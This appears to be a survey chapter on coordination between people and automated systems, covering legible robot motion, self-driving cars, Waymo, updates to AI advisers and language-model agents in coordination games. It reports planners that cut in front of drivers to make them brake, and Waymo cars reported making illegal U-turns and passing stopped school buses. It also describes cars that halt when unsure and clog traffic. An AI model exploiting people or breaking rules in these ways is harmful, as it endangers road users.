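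The type of motion had no significant effect on how accurately people judged which attempts were about to fail, although legible motion should have helped. With only ten people in each of the six groups, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The timing of the corrections also suggests that people had little use for the early information that the score rewards. When they corrected a robot with legible motion, it had on average already completed 84 per cent of its path if it was usually right and 96 per cent if it was usually wrong. By then, the goal is clear from most paths.

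The robot's track record mattered more. When the robot was usually wrong, people failed to correct 11 per cent of the mistakes it was about to make, compared with only 3 per cent when it was usually right. But they also needlessly corrected 10 per cent of the better robot's attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 2 per cent of the worse robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected more of a competent robot and stepped in at the first sign of trouble. A formula based only on the shape of the current path leaves out what people have learned from earlier attempts.

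*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with systems meant for people with motor impairments, in which the user and the robot steer an arm together. The user pushes a joystick, and the robot guesses which object they want and helps the arm towards it. The robot's motion has to show this guess, because the robot has no goal of its own to reveal. If the user can see that the guess is right, they can stop steering.

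Liu and colleagues score each possible robot action a by

L(a) = log π(a | θ*) − log max π(a | θ)

where π(a | θ) is how likely a person heading for object θ would be to make that move, θ* is the object the robot has guessed, and the maximum is over all the other objects. A score of zero means that the move fits θ* no better than the strongest alternative. The robot chooses the action that maximises λL(a) + Q(a), where Q is higher the closer the action brings the arm to θ*. With λ = 0, this is ordinary shared control.

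The researchers first tested this in a simulation with 20 people and two objects close together. They paused the trial halfway and asked participants which object the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, participants were right 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. They were right 96 per cent of the time with λ = 5 and 99 per cent with λ = 10.

Participants found the robot most intuitive at the strongest setting, λ = 10, but not clearly better to work with. Average ratings for intuitiveness rose from 3.90 out of 10 with ordinary assistance to 6.70 at the middle setting and 8.35 at the strongest, while ratings for collaboration went from 4.25 to 7.00 and then 6.95. Some participants said the robot was too assertive at λ = 10, which suggests that people can find a robot's movement clear and still dislike how forceful it is.

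Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 cm apart.

| Average per person | Ordinary assistance | Legible assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitiveness (out of 10) | 5.08 | 8.25 |
| Collaboration (out of 10) | 5.28 | 8.17 |
| Strength of joystick input | 19.96 | 14.50 |
| Time to complete the task | 9.91 s | 11.13 s |

All four differences were significant. The arm had a speed limit, so here the less direct path took about 12 per cent longer. People steered 27 per cent less, which may matter more than a second's delay to someone who finds a joystick tiring.

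Using two boxes also made the observer model's task easy, because there was only one alternative to rule out. Liu and colleagues did not test cluttered tables or cases in which the robot is confident but wrong. Legible motion should make a wrong guess easier to notice. But a confident robot takes more control of the arm, so the user might find its mistake harder to overrule.

### Passing a robot in a corridor

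Most research on legible motion tries to reveal the robot's destination, but Goyal and colleagues looked at a case where this may be the wrong thing to show people. When a person and a robot meet in a corridor, the robot's destination is usually obvious. A straight path down the middle is predictable and, in the formal sense, legible, but it doesn't show the person which side the robot will pass on.

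In the first experiment, 45 people walked up and down a corridor to put stickers on a board at each end while a wheeled robot came the other way. People moved more smoothly when the robot's motion showed which side it would pass on than when it showed where it was going, particularly if the robot could change which side it chose. They also found the robot more competent and the encounter less demanding.

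A second experiment, also with 45 people, studied the effect of distraction. Earlier work had assumed that observers watch the robot closely, but people in a corridor may be texting or carrying something. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by dividing every cost in the observer's formula by a number λ (unrelated to the λ in shared control). In the cup example, λ = 3 would lower the probability that the observer gives the robot's goal after seeing the exaggerated path from 0.86 to 0.65, and a very large λ would leave the observer with an even guess. In the experiment, legible motion still helped distracted people move smoothly, although their ratings of the robot did not consistently show the benefit.

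## Automated cars: unwritten rules among human drivers

Like people in a corridor, drivers have to work out who will pass whom, but at higher speeds. Traffic law tells them which side of the road to use and what a red light means, but they settle many other questions by how they move, including who goes first through a narrow gap, who makes room for a merging car, and whether a slowing car will wait. In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024), Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction, explains that road users combine elements of movement to make and accept offers, make requests and show urgency. An automated car can obey every traffic law and still get these signals wrong.

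### Eleven seconds at the kerb

The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a study by Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen. They analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, which enthusiasts had filmed while trying out automated cars. In one video, a family of four wants to cross a residential street in the United States where there is no pedestrian crossing. If we read what happens as an exchange between people, it goes like this:

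1. The car slows down as it approaches, which looks like an offer to let the family cross.
2. The two adults wave the car on, declining the offer.
3. The car stops right beside them and stays there for 11 seconds. A human driver who did this would seem to be insisting.
4. The family accepts and starts to cross.
5. The car moves off, and they jump back onto the pavement.

Someone in the back seat then winds down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

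Slowing down and stopping near pedestrians are sensible, but people take a long stop as a promise to wait, and the car didn't wait. The family quickly inferred a goal from the stop, as legible motion should allow, but it was the wrong goal. The car could have prevented the misunderstanding by acting on the wave or by staying still once the family had stepped into the road.

According to Brown, the car stopped to avoid hitting the pedestrians but couldn't interpret their signals. The video doesn't show what the software calculated. The software may have failed to detect the wave, or detected it but had no rule for responding. Enthusiasts chose what to film and upload, so the footage doesn't show how often such exchanges fail, but Brown says this exchange resembles the main problem the researchers found.

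His article, first published as The Conversation's *Driverless cars*, describes a wider tendency for automated cars to stop in the middle of the road as soon as they perceive a problem. Other people still have to interpret the stop, and it can create new dangers, even though stopping may look like the safe choice in uncertain situations.

### Planning for the other driver's response

Engineers traditionally treated other drivers as moving obstacles, so the car predicted where each one would go and planned to stay out of the way. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) argues that this makes a car defensive and hard to understand. This approach also leaves out how the car's own movements affect other drivers. If a car starts to edge into the next lane, a driver there may slow down and make room. A planner that ignores this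 response may never find a gap.

Their planner solves one optimisation problem inside another:

u_R* = argmax R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H*(x₀, u_R))

u_H*(x₀, u_R) = argmax R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H)

Here x₀ is the current situation, u_R is the automated car's planned steering and acceleration, and u_H is the person's. R_R and R_H are the car's and the person's rewards, and "argmax" means the choice that gives the highest reward. The second line gives the person's predicted best response to each plan the car might follow. The first line gives the plan with the best predicted outcome for the car.

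The person's reward is a weighted sum of features such as the distances to other cars and to the edges of the road. To find the weights, the researchers recorded people in a driving simulator and used inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the reward that best explains a person's actions. The method allows for imperfect driving by assuming that people usually, but not always, choose actions with high rewards.

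In this model, the car chooses its actions and the person responds to them. In a full game, the person could also try to influence the car. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) does not solve the full game because the calculation is intractable when speed and steering can vary continuously, and because people tend not to play equilibria in everyday tasks. The car replans at every step, so it can respond if the person does something unexpected.

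One result was a car that backs up slightly at a four-way stop to get the other driver to go first. This can happen without any rule about politeness. Suppose, as an invented example, that the car gets a reward of 10 if the other driver crosses first and loses 1 for any movement of its own. The other driver gains 5 by going but loses more the closer the car is to their path.

| Car's plan | Person's reward for going | Person's reward for waiting | Predicted response | Car's reward |
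|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge forward | 5 − 9 = −4 | 0 | Wait | −1 |
| Stay still | 5 − 6 = −1 | 0 | Wait | 0 |
| Edge back | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0 | Go | 9 |

The car edges back because it predicts that the person will go only if it backs up. Unlike the planner for a legible robot arm, it doesn't calculate what the person will believe about its goal. This makes the method simpler, but the result depends on the person responding as the reward model predicts. Someone who thought the car was backing up to park might keep waiting.

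With other rewards, the planner blocked two lanes to make a person move to a third, or merged in front of someone to make them slow down. Results from a user study in which people drove the other car suggest that the planner could produce the intended responses. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh (2020) writes that the studies suggest such cars can change lanes and coordinate at intersections safely and efficiently. These manoeuvres are short, however, and drivers who met such cars every day might learn to respond differently.

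Drivers also differ from one another. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues had the car test what kind of driver it was dealing with. Sadigh and colleagues write the car's reward for this as

H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁) + λ·r_goal

where b is the car's belief about the driver, H measures how uncertain that belief is, and r_goal is the reward for making progress. The car therefore gains by doing things that reveal how the driver behaves, and λ sets how much progress counts in comparison.

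Suppose a driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. If the car edges towards their lane, an attentive driver would brake 90 per cent of the time and a distracted one 20 per cent. Braking therefore raises the probability that the driver is attentive to 0.45/0.55, or 82 per cent, while not braking lowers it to 0.05/0.45, or 11 per cent. The researchers found that testing drivers in this way worked significantly better than just watching them. In one of their examples, the car abandons a merge when it detects that the driver is distracted.

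### From influencing drivers to exploiting them

Drivers who edge into a busy lane are trying to influence other drivers, and the car that backs up at the crossing helps the other driver. But the same equations also produce a car that cuts in front of someone to reach its own goal faster. The calculation uses the person's reward only to predict what they will do. Unless the designer includes the person's interests in the car's reward, R_R, making them brake does not lower that reward. A considerate driver who always brakes is then easier to take advantage of than an aggressive one who may not.

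Sadigh describes the aim as influencing drivers "positively" and towards safer outcomes, but the designer has to put that aim into the reward. One way would be to maximise R_R + αR_H, where α sets how much the person's reward counts. If merging raises the car's reward by 3 and lowers that of the driver behind by 5, the total changes by 3 − 5α, so the car merges when α = 0 and waits when α is above 0.6. This calculation doesn't determine which α is fair. A reward learned from how people drive may also be weak evidence of what they would consent to.

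A car that merges because it expects another driver to brake also creates a safety risk, because the driver may not brake. Sadigh's thesis warns that robots can endanger people by relying on inaccurate models learned from data.

Automation may also change how people treat each other. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado et al., 2023), people remotely drove robotic vehicles in a coordination game. Automatic braking made them more willing to give way, but automatic steering stopped them from developing a habit of returning favours, even after the researchers switched it off. Letting people communicate didn't help, because those with steering assistance rarely communicated. The automation was in people's own vehicles, so the experiment doesn't test Sadigh's planner, but it suggests that a helpful driving aid can weaken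 the cooperation that unwritten rules depend on.

### Self-play with thirty minutes of human driving

Cars trained through self-play can cause trouble in traffic even if they all keep to the same side of the road. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) point out in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* that these cars may drive much closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow.

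They trained agents by self-play with a penalty for departing from human driving, much like the one used in Diplomacy. The human model was a behaviour clone trained on 200 recorded traffic scenes of nine seconds each, 30 minutes in total. The reward was 1 for reaching a destination in time and 0 otherwise, with no terms for lanes, safe distances or right of way. A car that crashed or left the road was removed from the simulation and could no longer earn the reward.

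The table shows results for 10,000 scenes that the agents had not trained on. Either the same agent controlled every car, or it controlled one car while the others followed their recorded paths.

| Agent | Collisions with copies | Collisions with recorded drivers | Reached destination with copies | Reached destination with recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 85.7% | 67.4% |
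| Self-play with human penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% | 86.7% | 76.3% |
| Behaviour clone | 14.1% | 14.4% | 49.2% | 44.0% |

The penalty nearly halved collisions with recorded drivers, and the agents performed no worse with copies of themselves. The paper's headline figures, a 93 per cent success rate and a 3 per cent collision rate, are for agents driving with copies in the training scenes, which is a much easier test. The clone collided with recorded drivers about as rarely as the regularised agent did, but reached its destination far less often. It also left the road 19 per cent of the time, after which it could not collide with anything.

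More than 70 per cent of the recorded cars never cross another car's path, so averages over all cars understate the benefit. In training scenes where cars did cross paths, ordinary self-play agents collided with recorded drivers 40 to 65 per cent of the time. Agents trained with the penalty collided with recorded drivers only about 5 to 8 percentage points more often than with copies of themselves. After watching 50 scenes, Cornelisse and Vinitsky concluded that these agents' driving style fitted better with the recorded drivers' and that they kept more distance from other cars. Extra distance would help with almost any partner, so not all of the improvement comes from following human conventions.

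### Recorded drivers cannot brake

A recorded car can't react, so it may hit the agent from behind if the agent stops where the original car kept going. In their 2026 study, Cornelisse and colleagues therefore counted at-fault collisions separately from all contacts. With 30 minutes of human data, all contacts fell from 2.7 to 2.0 per cent, a smaller drop than in at-fault collisions, because contacts that were not the agent's fault rose from 0.6 to 1.3 per cent. One possible reason for the rise is that the agents no longer rushed. They took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds without human data, and a recorded car can more easily hit a slower one.

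Real crash reports need similar care. When a driver rear-ends an automated car, the car may have braked unexpectedly, or the driver may have been looking at a phone. A count of rear-end crashes doesn't separate these causes, so it can't show how often automated cars surprise people.

Cornelisse and colleagues trained their agents on 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving. The agents regularised with human data kept longer following distances, avoided cutting in and gave way at intersections. They also caused fewer and less severe collisions than ordinary self-play agents. The impact changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour in 2.0 per cent of the collisions they caused, compared with 23.3 per cent of those caused by ordinary self-play agents. The researchers think ordinary self-play encourages haste because rewards count for less the later they come. People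 want to arrive on time, which usually doesn't require arriving as soon as possible.

They contrast this with two projects from 2025. GIGAFLOW produced cautious, natural-looking driving without human recordings, but it needed nine separately tuned reward terms. Chang and colleagues used a human model in self-play, but trained it on all 500,000 scenes in Waymo's dataset. A small amount of human driving data seems enough for a large improvement, at least in simulation.

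More humanlike driving is also not always safer. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving scored higher for realism than the agent with 30 minutes of data (0.755 against 0.725), but its at-fault collision rate was more than twice as high, at 1.6 per cent. In the 200 hardest scenes, the regularised agents' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is still unclear how well the results carry over to real roads.

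### Waymo's more assertive cars

The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company needed more assertive cars to expand in San Francisco, because overly passive ones disrupt traffic.

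An extract from the article in Human Progress describes a regular passenger who used to avoid taking Waymo cars downtown because one had been stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture. She now thinks they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver, and maybe better. In the Journal's report, a pedestrian was taken "off guard" when a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it at a crosswalk. The same change that helps the people behind a car can make the car harder to deal with for the person in front.

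electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) says the cars now hesitate less, pass obstacles more closely and overtake faster. It also mentions illegal U-turns and cars that roll through stop signs. Reports often describe all of this as aggressive driving, but traffic law and custom can disagree:

| What a car does | Traffic law | Custom |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for minutes behind a double-parked car | Generally allows it | Drivers behind expect it to go around |
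| Hesitates for a long time before taking its turn | Generally allows it | Others may think it is giving way |
| Rolls slowly through a stop sign | Forbids it | Common enough to be called a "California stop" |
| Passes a school bus that has stopped with flashing red lights | Forbids it | People expect it to stop |

According to MotorBiscuit, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation after Waymo cars allegedly passed stopped school buses, and schools in Austin reported 19 violations. Police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a citation, because state law required a human driver for one. EVMagz's *Waymo Robotaxis Shift to More Assertive Driving Style, Confirmed by Alphabet Unit* reported that a California law due to take effect in July 2026 would allow the state to hold operating companies liable.

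If local drivers often make rolling stops, an agent that stays close to human driving may learn to make them too, along with useful habits such as giving way. The Diplomacy agents had the same problem with bad human habits. A designer who wants the car to follow custom only where the law allows needs to specify the legal limits separately.

Waymo has confirmed that it changed how its cars drive. But the examples in the news are individual sightings, so they don't show whether traffic around the cars became smoother or more dangerous overall.

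### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but may ask for a confirmation check before going. The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many cars requested checks at around the same time that a backlog built up, and the delays left some cars waiting and added to the congestion.

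Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes cars that stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, some of them blocking intersections. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it on Sunday evening. One passenger waited for several minutes, phoned customer support, then got out and walked. He says in The Drive's *Waymos Just Gave Up When a Blackout Took Down San Francisco’s Traffic* (2025) that many people were crossing the streets because the lights were out, and he believes the car didn't know what to do.

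If he was right, the four-way-stop rule wasn't enough. It tells cars to stop and take turns, but it doesn't create a gap in a steady stream of pedestrians, so a car that waits for everyone else to finish might never get a turn. A human driver might creep forward to see whether anyone lets them through, as the 2018 planner learned to do at an intersection.

Waymo gave a different explanation, that it lacked the capacity to answer the cars' requests for help. Both causes could have contributed, since a car in a confusing crowd is probably more likely to ask for help. The 7,000 crossings don't settle this, because the figure doesn't show how long the cars took or how many others got stuck. So the episode is not clear evidence that the cars misunderstood human customs.

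It does show how hesitation can affect a whole fleet. One unsure human driver holds up one intersection, but cars running the same software may all become unsure under the same conditions. In another report, Fortune (2025) cites Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, who found the scale of the disruption concerning. The report also notes that companies generally program automated cars to stop when unsure, a tendency Brown had described two years earlier.

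During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park so it could return them to their depots in waves. In January 2026, Smart Cities Dive reported that the company was rolling out a fleet-wide update to give the cars more context about regional power cuts. The update may reduce the number of confirmation requests, but the cars will still have to take turns with the people crossing at dark signals.

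## Software updates that break what users had learned

The pedestrian surprised by a newly assertive Waymo may have learned what to expect from older, more timid cars. People who use a system for long enough get to know its habits, as Overcooked players did when they learned to keep out of the self-play agent's corner. A developer can then replace the system overnight, and what users learned may no longer apply. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, using AI advisers that recommend an answer for a person to accept or reject.

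Suppose a program predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital, and a doctor uses its predictions to decide who gets a place in an expensive outpatient scheme. She has noticed that it is often wrong about older patients with high blood pressure, so she ignores it for them and relies on it for everyone else. Researchers call her picture of where the program goes wrong a mental model of its errors. This model improves her decisions in much the way a convention would and is just as easy to disrupt, though it isn't a convention in Lewis's sense because the expectations are all on her side.

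### Learning where Marvin goes wrong

Bansal and colleagues used a simple game to study how people learn when to trust an AI. Objects of various shapes, sizes and colours move along an assembly line, and the player judges whether each one is defective. An AI adviser called Marvin recommends an answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents. The player can instead press a "compute" button, which gives the right answer but earns nothing. The game chooses the rule for defects at random, so players can only do well by learning when to trust Marvin.

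If p is the probability that Marvin is right, accepting pays on average when

4p − 16(1 − p) > 0

which means p > 0.8. A player should therefore press the button unless Marvin is right more than 80 per cent of the time for that kind of object.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a companion study, traces how one player learned that the AI adviser, Marvin, was wrong about small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, she stopped accepting its advice on those but kept accepting it on small blue ones. After more losses, she stopped trusting it on small blue circles too. She then made another mistake on a red one before working out that the colour didn't matter. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds and none after she had found the rule.

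### A better adviser and a lower score

An update can make what users have learned about an AI adviser out of date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old version gets 80 of 100 cases right, the new version gets 85 right, and these include 70 cases that both get right.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 70 | 10 |
| Old version wrong | 15 | 5 |

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves the old version's successes with a compatibility score:

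compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

The new version is correct in 70 of the 80 cases the old version got right, a ratio of 70/80 = 0.875. The other 10 are new errors, in cases where the user had learned to trust the old version.

With the payoffs from the game, we can calculate what three kinds of user would earn over the 100 cases.

| How the user decides | With the old version | With the new version |
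|---|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| Accepts only where the old version was right | $3.20 | $1.20 |
| Accepts only where the current version is right | $3.20 | $3.40 |

The update helps a user who never learned anything about the adviser's errors, but a user who had learned them perfectly loses $2.00. Each new error costs that user 16 cents, plus the 4 cents that the old version would have earned. The user gains nothing from the 15 cases that the new version gets right for the first time, because the user still presses the button in those cases.

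The user can't fix this just by noticing that the adviser has changed. In the cases the user used to trust, the new version is right 87.5 per cent of the time, so its advice is still worth accepting. In the other 20 cases, it is right 75 per cent of the time, which is too low to make accepting worthwhile. The old habits therefore remain the best policy until the user learns what the new errors have in common.

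A compatibility of 0.875 is close to what chance would give, though it sounds high. If the new version's 15 errors fell at random among the 100 cases, it would keep about 85 per cent of the old version's right answers. The score also assumes that the user had learned to trust the old version in every case it got right, and few real users will have done so.

In experiments with people, Bansal and colleagues found that an update that made an AI more accurate could lower the team's performance if it was incompatible with what people had learned. They then trained classifiers for three high-stakes tasks and found that current learning algorithms did not produce compatible updates. This is unsurprising because ordinary training reduces the total number of errors without regard to where users expect the remaining ones.

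### Paying for compatibility with accuracy

Their remedy was to penalise new errors when retraining the model. Training then minimises

L + λ·D

where L is the new version's usual training loss and D counts its loss only on examples that the old version got right. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. As λ grows, training puts more weight on keeping old successes and less on correcting old mistakes, so the new version may end up less accurate than it could have been.

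Suppose that retraining with the penalty gives a version that is right on 83 of the 100 cases, including 78 of the 80 that the old version got right. Compatibility rises to 0.975. A user with the old habits now earns $2.80 instead of $1.20, while one who has learned the new errors perfectly earns $3.32 instead of $3.40. If users need 100 cases to learn the new errors, the more accurate version, trained without the penalty, is $1.60 behind at that point. It then gains 8 cents per 100 cases, so it needs another 2,000 cases to catch up. But a user who accepts everything gets no benefit from the penalty and earns $0.60 instead of $1.00.

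Bansal and colleagues report that their method lets developers choose how much accuracy to trade for compatibility and can produce updates that are more compatible and still accurate. The right choice depends on how long people will use the new version and how much they had learned about the old one.

The harm an update does also depends on which cases each person sees. A new error about children matters little to a doctor who treats only adults. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore adjusted the penalty for new errors to individual users. One variant improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 71.9 per cent for one user in the tests and worsened it by 20.7 per cent for another.

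### Errors that people can learn

Compatibility is worth protecting only if users had learned the old version's errors. *Beyond Accuracy* used the assembly-line game to test which errors people can learn, with 25 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in each condition.

Workers earned more when Marvin's errors followed one rule, such as "red and square", than when they followed two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Earnings also tended to fall when objects had more visible features, since any feature might explain an error.

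Consistency mattered too. The researchers changed how often Marvin erred on objects that fitted the rule and on objects that didn't.

| Errors on objects that fit the rule | Errors on other objects | Did workers learn whom to trust and when? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Yes |
| 85% | 0% | Yes, but with more difficulty |
| 70% | 0% | Yes, but with more difficulty |
| 85% | 15% | Hardly: correct decisions stayed near 50% |

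In the last condition, Marvin was sometimes wrong about objects for which workers had good reason to trust it. The payoffs may also explain part of this result. With a 15 per cent error rate, accepting Marvin's advice earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so even a worker who knew the rule would often have lost money by following it and had little incentive to keep doing so.

The researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter of the workers to filter out people who weren't trying. This probably also removed some who tried and failed, so the results may overstate how well people learn. The game also makes learning easier by showing workers the outcome after every decision, whereas a doctor has to wait weeks to find out whether a patient comes back to hospital.

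Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers should sometimes choose a slightly less accurate model if its errors are easier for users to learn. This is harder with a language model, whose errors rarely follow a rule based on two or three features of the input.

### Language models that lose right answers

Many organisations use language models with a prompt they have carefully tested on one version. When the developer releases a new version, the easiest option is to keep the prompt and switch models. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tests the effect of doing this. The researchers kept the prompts the same, had the models grade how well a passage answers a search query on a scale from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human ones.

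The table shows some of the results for a prompt that asks directly for a grade. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all query–passage pairs, with accuracy averaged over two test collections. The last column is an approximate compatibility score calculated from them.

| Update | Right before | Right after | Right before, wrong after | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 58.0 | 37.2 | 28.0 | 0.52 |
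| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 58.8 | 45.8 | 22.6 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23.4 | 38.3 | 6.7 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 | 52.8 | 58.0 | 5.7 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 | 48.3 | 48.9 | 2.3 | 0.95 |

The reported losses fit as shares of all pairs. They can't be shares of the old version's correct grades, as Yu and colleagues describe them, because losing 28 per cent of those grades would have lowered GPT-4o Mini's accuracy of 58 per cent by at most about 16 percentage points, and it fell by about 21.

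Llama 3.1 is the clearest case of a better model failing where its predecessor succeeded. Its accuracy was well over 1.5 times Llama 3's, yet it got wrong more than a quarter of the grades that Llama 3 had got right. The two Gemini Flash versions, released within a few months of each other in 2026, agreed much more closely. Some of their differences may be noise, since individual grades could have changed between repeated runs even though overall accuracy barely did.

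The prompt made a large difference. When a second prompt had the models answer a set of questions about the passage before grading it, GPT-5 Mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o Mini. So an organisation can't tell from someone else's experience whether an update will work well with its own prompt.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied the same kind of loss in small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In one example, a teacher has five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday. Each class has 15 students, who each pay $15. Qwen 2.5 gave the correct weekly income of $7,425. Qwen 3, with its reasoning mode switched off, gave $2,925, the result of counting the five weekday classes only once. A user who had checked the old model on problems like this would have had no reason to expect the mistake.

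On a set of multiple-choice questions, such losses occurred mostly where the old model was already unsure. Across five updates within a model family, the old model had been less confident in a lost answer than in a kept one in 74 to 84 per cent of comparisons. On one set of programming problems, the figure was 44 to 64 per cent, where chance would give 50 per cent.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old model. This recovers some lost answers, but it also gives up some that only the new model gets right. Only one of the three cases they discuss in detail showed a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three of 164 programming problems.

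Users may not notice when an update makes a system worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reviews studies in which people often kept trusting a system after such an update, and others in which they assumed by default that the system would improve. It also cites evidence that just telling people about an update can help repair their trust after a failure.

### Lost habits and a new tone

An update can also upset people's habits without making any answers wrong, for instance by making a model better at following instructions. When Anthropic released its language model Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it warned that prompts written for earlier models could now give unexpected results. Those models had interpreted some instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, but the new one took them literally. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* advises people to reread their standing instructions,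 because the model may now follow "be brief" more precisely. Someone who had learned to write that to get one page instead of three might now get a paragraph.

A compatibility score would not detect this, because the long answer and the short one may both be correct. It is unclear how many people it affected. Paweł Huryn, who writes a product management newsletter, said in *The Ultimate Guide to Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) that old prompts "still work, mostly".

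The best-documented disruption came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. According to *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), the switch was immediate and users had no choice. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that they called the newer models "cold" and "robotic", and that OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

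Some of these complaints came from people who had lost a tool whose behaviour they could predict, and others from people who missed its manner or felt they had lost a companion. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) sorted 1,482 posts by what they expressed. About 13 per cent described practical dependence on GPT-4o, such as having built prompts and working routines around its quirks. One user called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". About 27 per cent expressed emotional attachment. The 6.3 per cent that expressed both made up almost half of the posts about practical dependence. Roughly two thirds of all posts expressed neither.

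Some users thought GPT-5 was less capable or less creative, so even the practical complaints weren't all about predictability. Comparing former GPT-4o users with people new to ChatGPT would help separate the causes. Newcomers have no habits from GPT-4o, so if they also find GPT-5 cold, the problem is its style. If only the former users get poor results, and they do better after rewriting their prompts, the problem is lost predictability.

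## Language-model agents as partners

The agents in the earlier cases had to learn what people do from recordings or manage without knowing. A language model has already learned from a huge amount of human writing, so it may know many human conventions without special training. Two models from different companies might agree because they learned from much the same text.

Knowing a convention isn't enough to make a model a good partner, though. A Hanabi player also has to apply the convention at the right moment and have some reason to think the partner applies it too. A model could explain all of the H-Group's rules and still fail at either.

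### A light that means cat or dog

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested models in small games that each isolate one difficulty. One was the cat-and-dog game from off-belief learning, in which Alice can either signal with a light without losing points or give up 5 points to remove the wall and show Bob the animal. Bob then either guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess. The models were given the rules in plain English and told to play in a way that would work with an independently developed partner.

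Let p be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice means it. If he guesses, signalling earns on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

and removing the wall earns 5. Signalling is therefore better only if p > 0.75. With two equally good codes and no agreement, p is one half and signalling averages 0.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini recognised in its written reasoning that the code was arbitrary, with "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", and that a guaranteed 5 points was very safe. Its mistake was to rely on the code anyway. It turned the light on for a cat because an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a light is an active warning, so it naturally meant a dog. GPT-5.2 never considered declining to guess, and the pair lost 10 points.

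The researchers also tested each model 100 times on the same situation. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75 per cent of trials. When it was told that its partner was an identical copy, the rate fell to about 5 per cent, and it turned on the light no matter which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did best in the original version. They nearly always removed the wall as Alice and declined to guess as Bob if they saw only the light.

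Newer models did not reliably do better. The table shows how often three of them removed the wall, depending on how much reasoning the researchers had them do first.

| Model | Low reasoning effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Extra reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a lot, but it lowered GPT-5 mini's average score from 3.23 to 0.86 because longer reasoning more often ended with the model imagining that it shared a convention with its partner.

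### Programs that agree only with themselves

A language model can also write a program that plays the game, instead of choosing each move itself. Developers already use models this way to control robots. Hayler and colleagues had five models write programs for the cat-and-dog game, with each program covering both roles, Alice and Bob. They then paired one program's Alice with another program's Bob.

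| Model that wrote the program | Both roles from one program | Two programs by the same model | Paired with other models' programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
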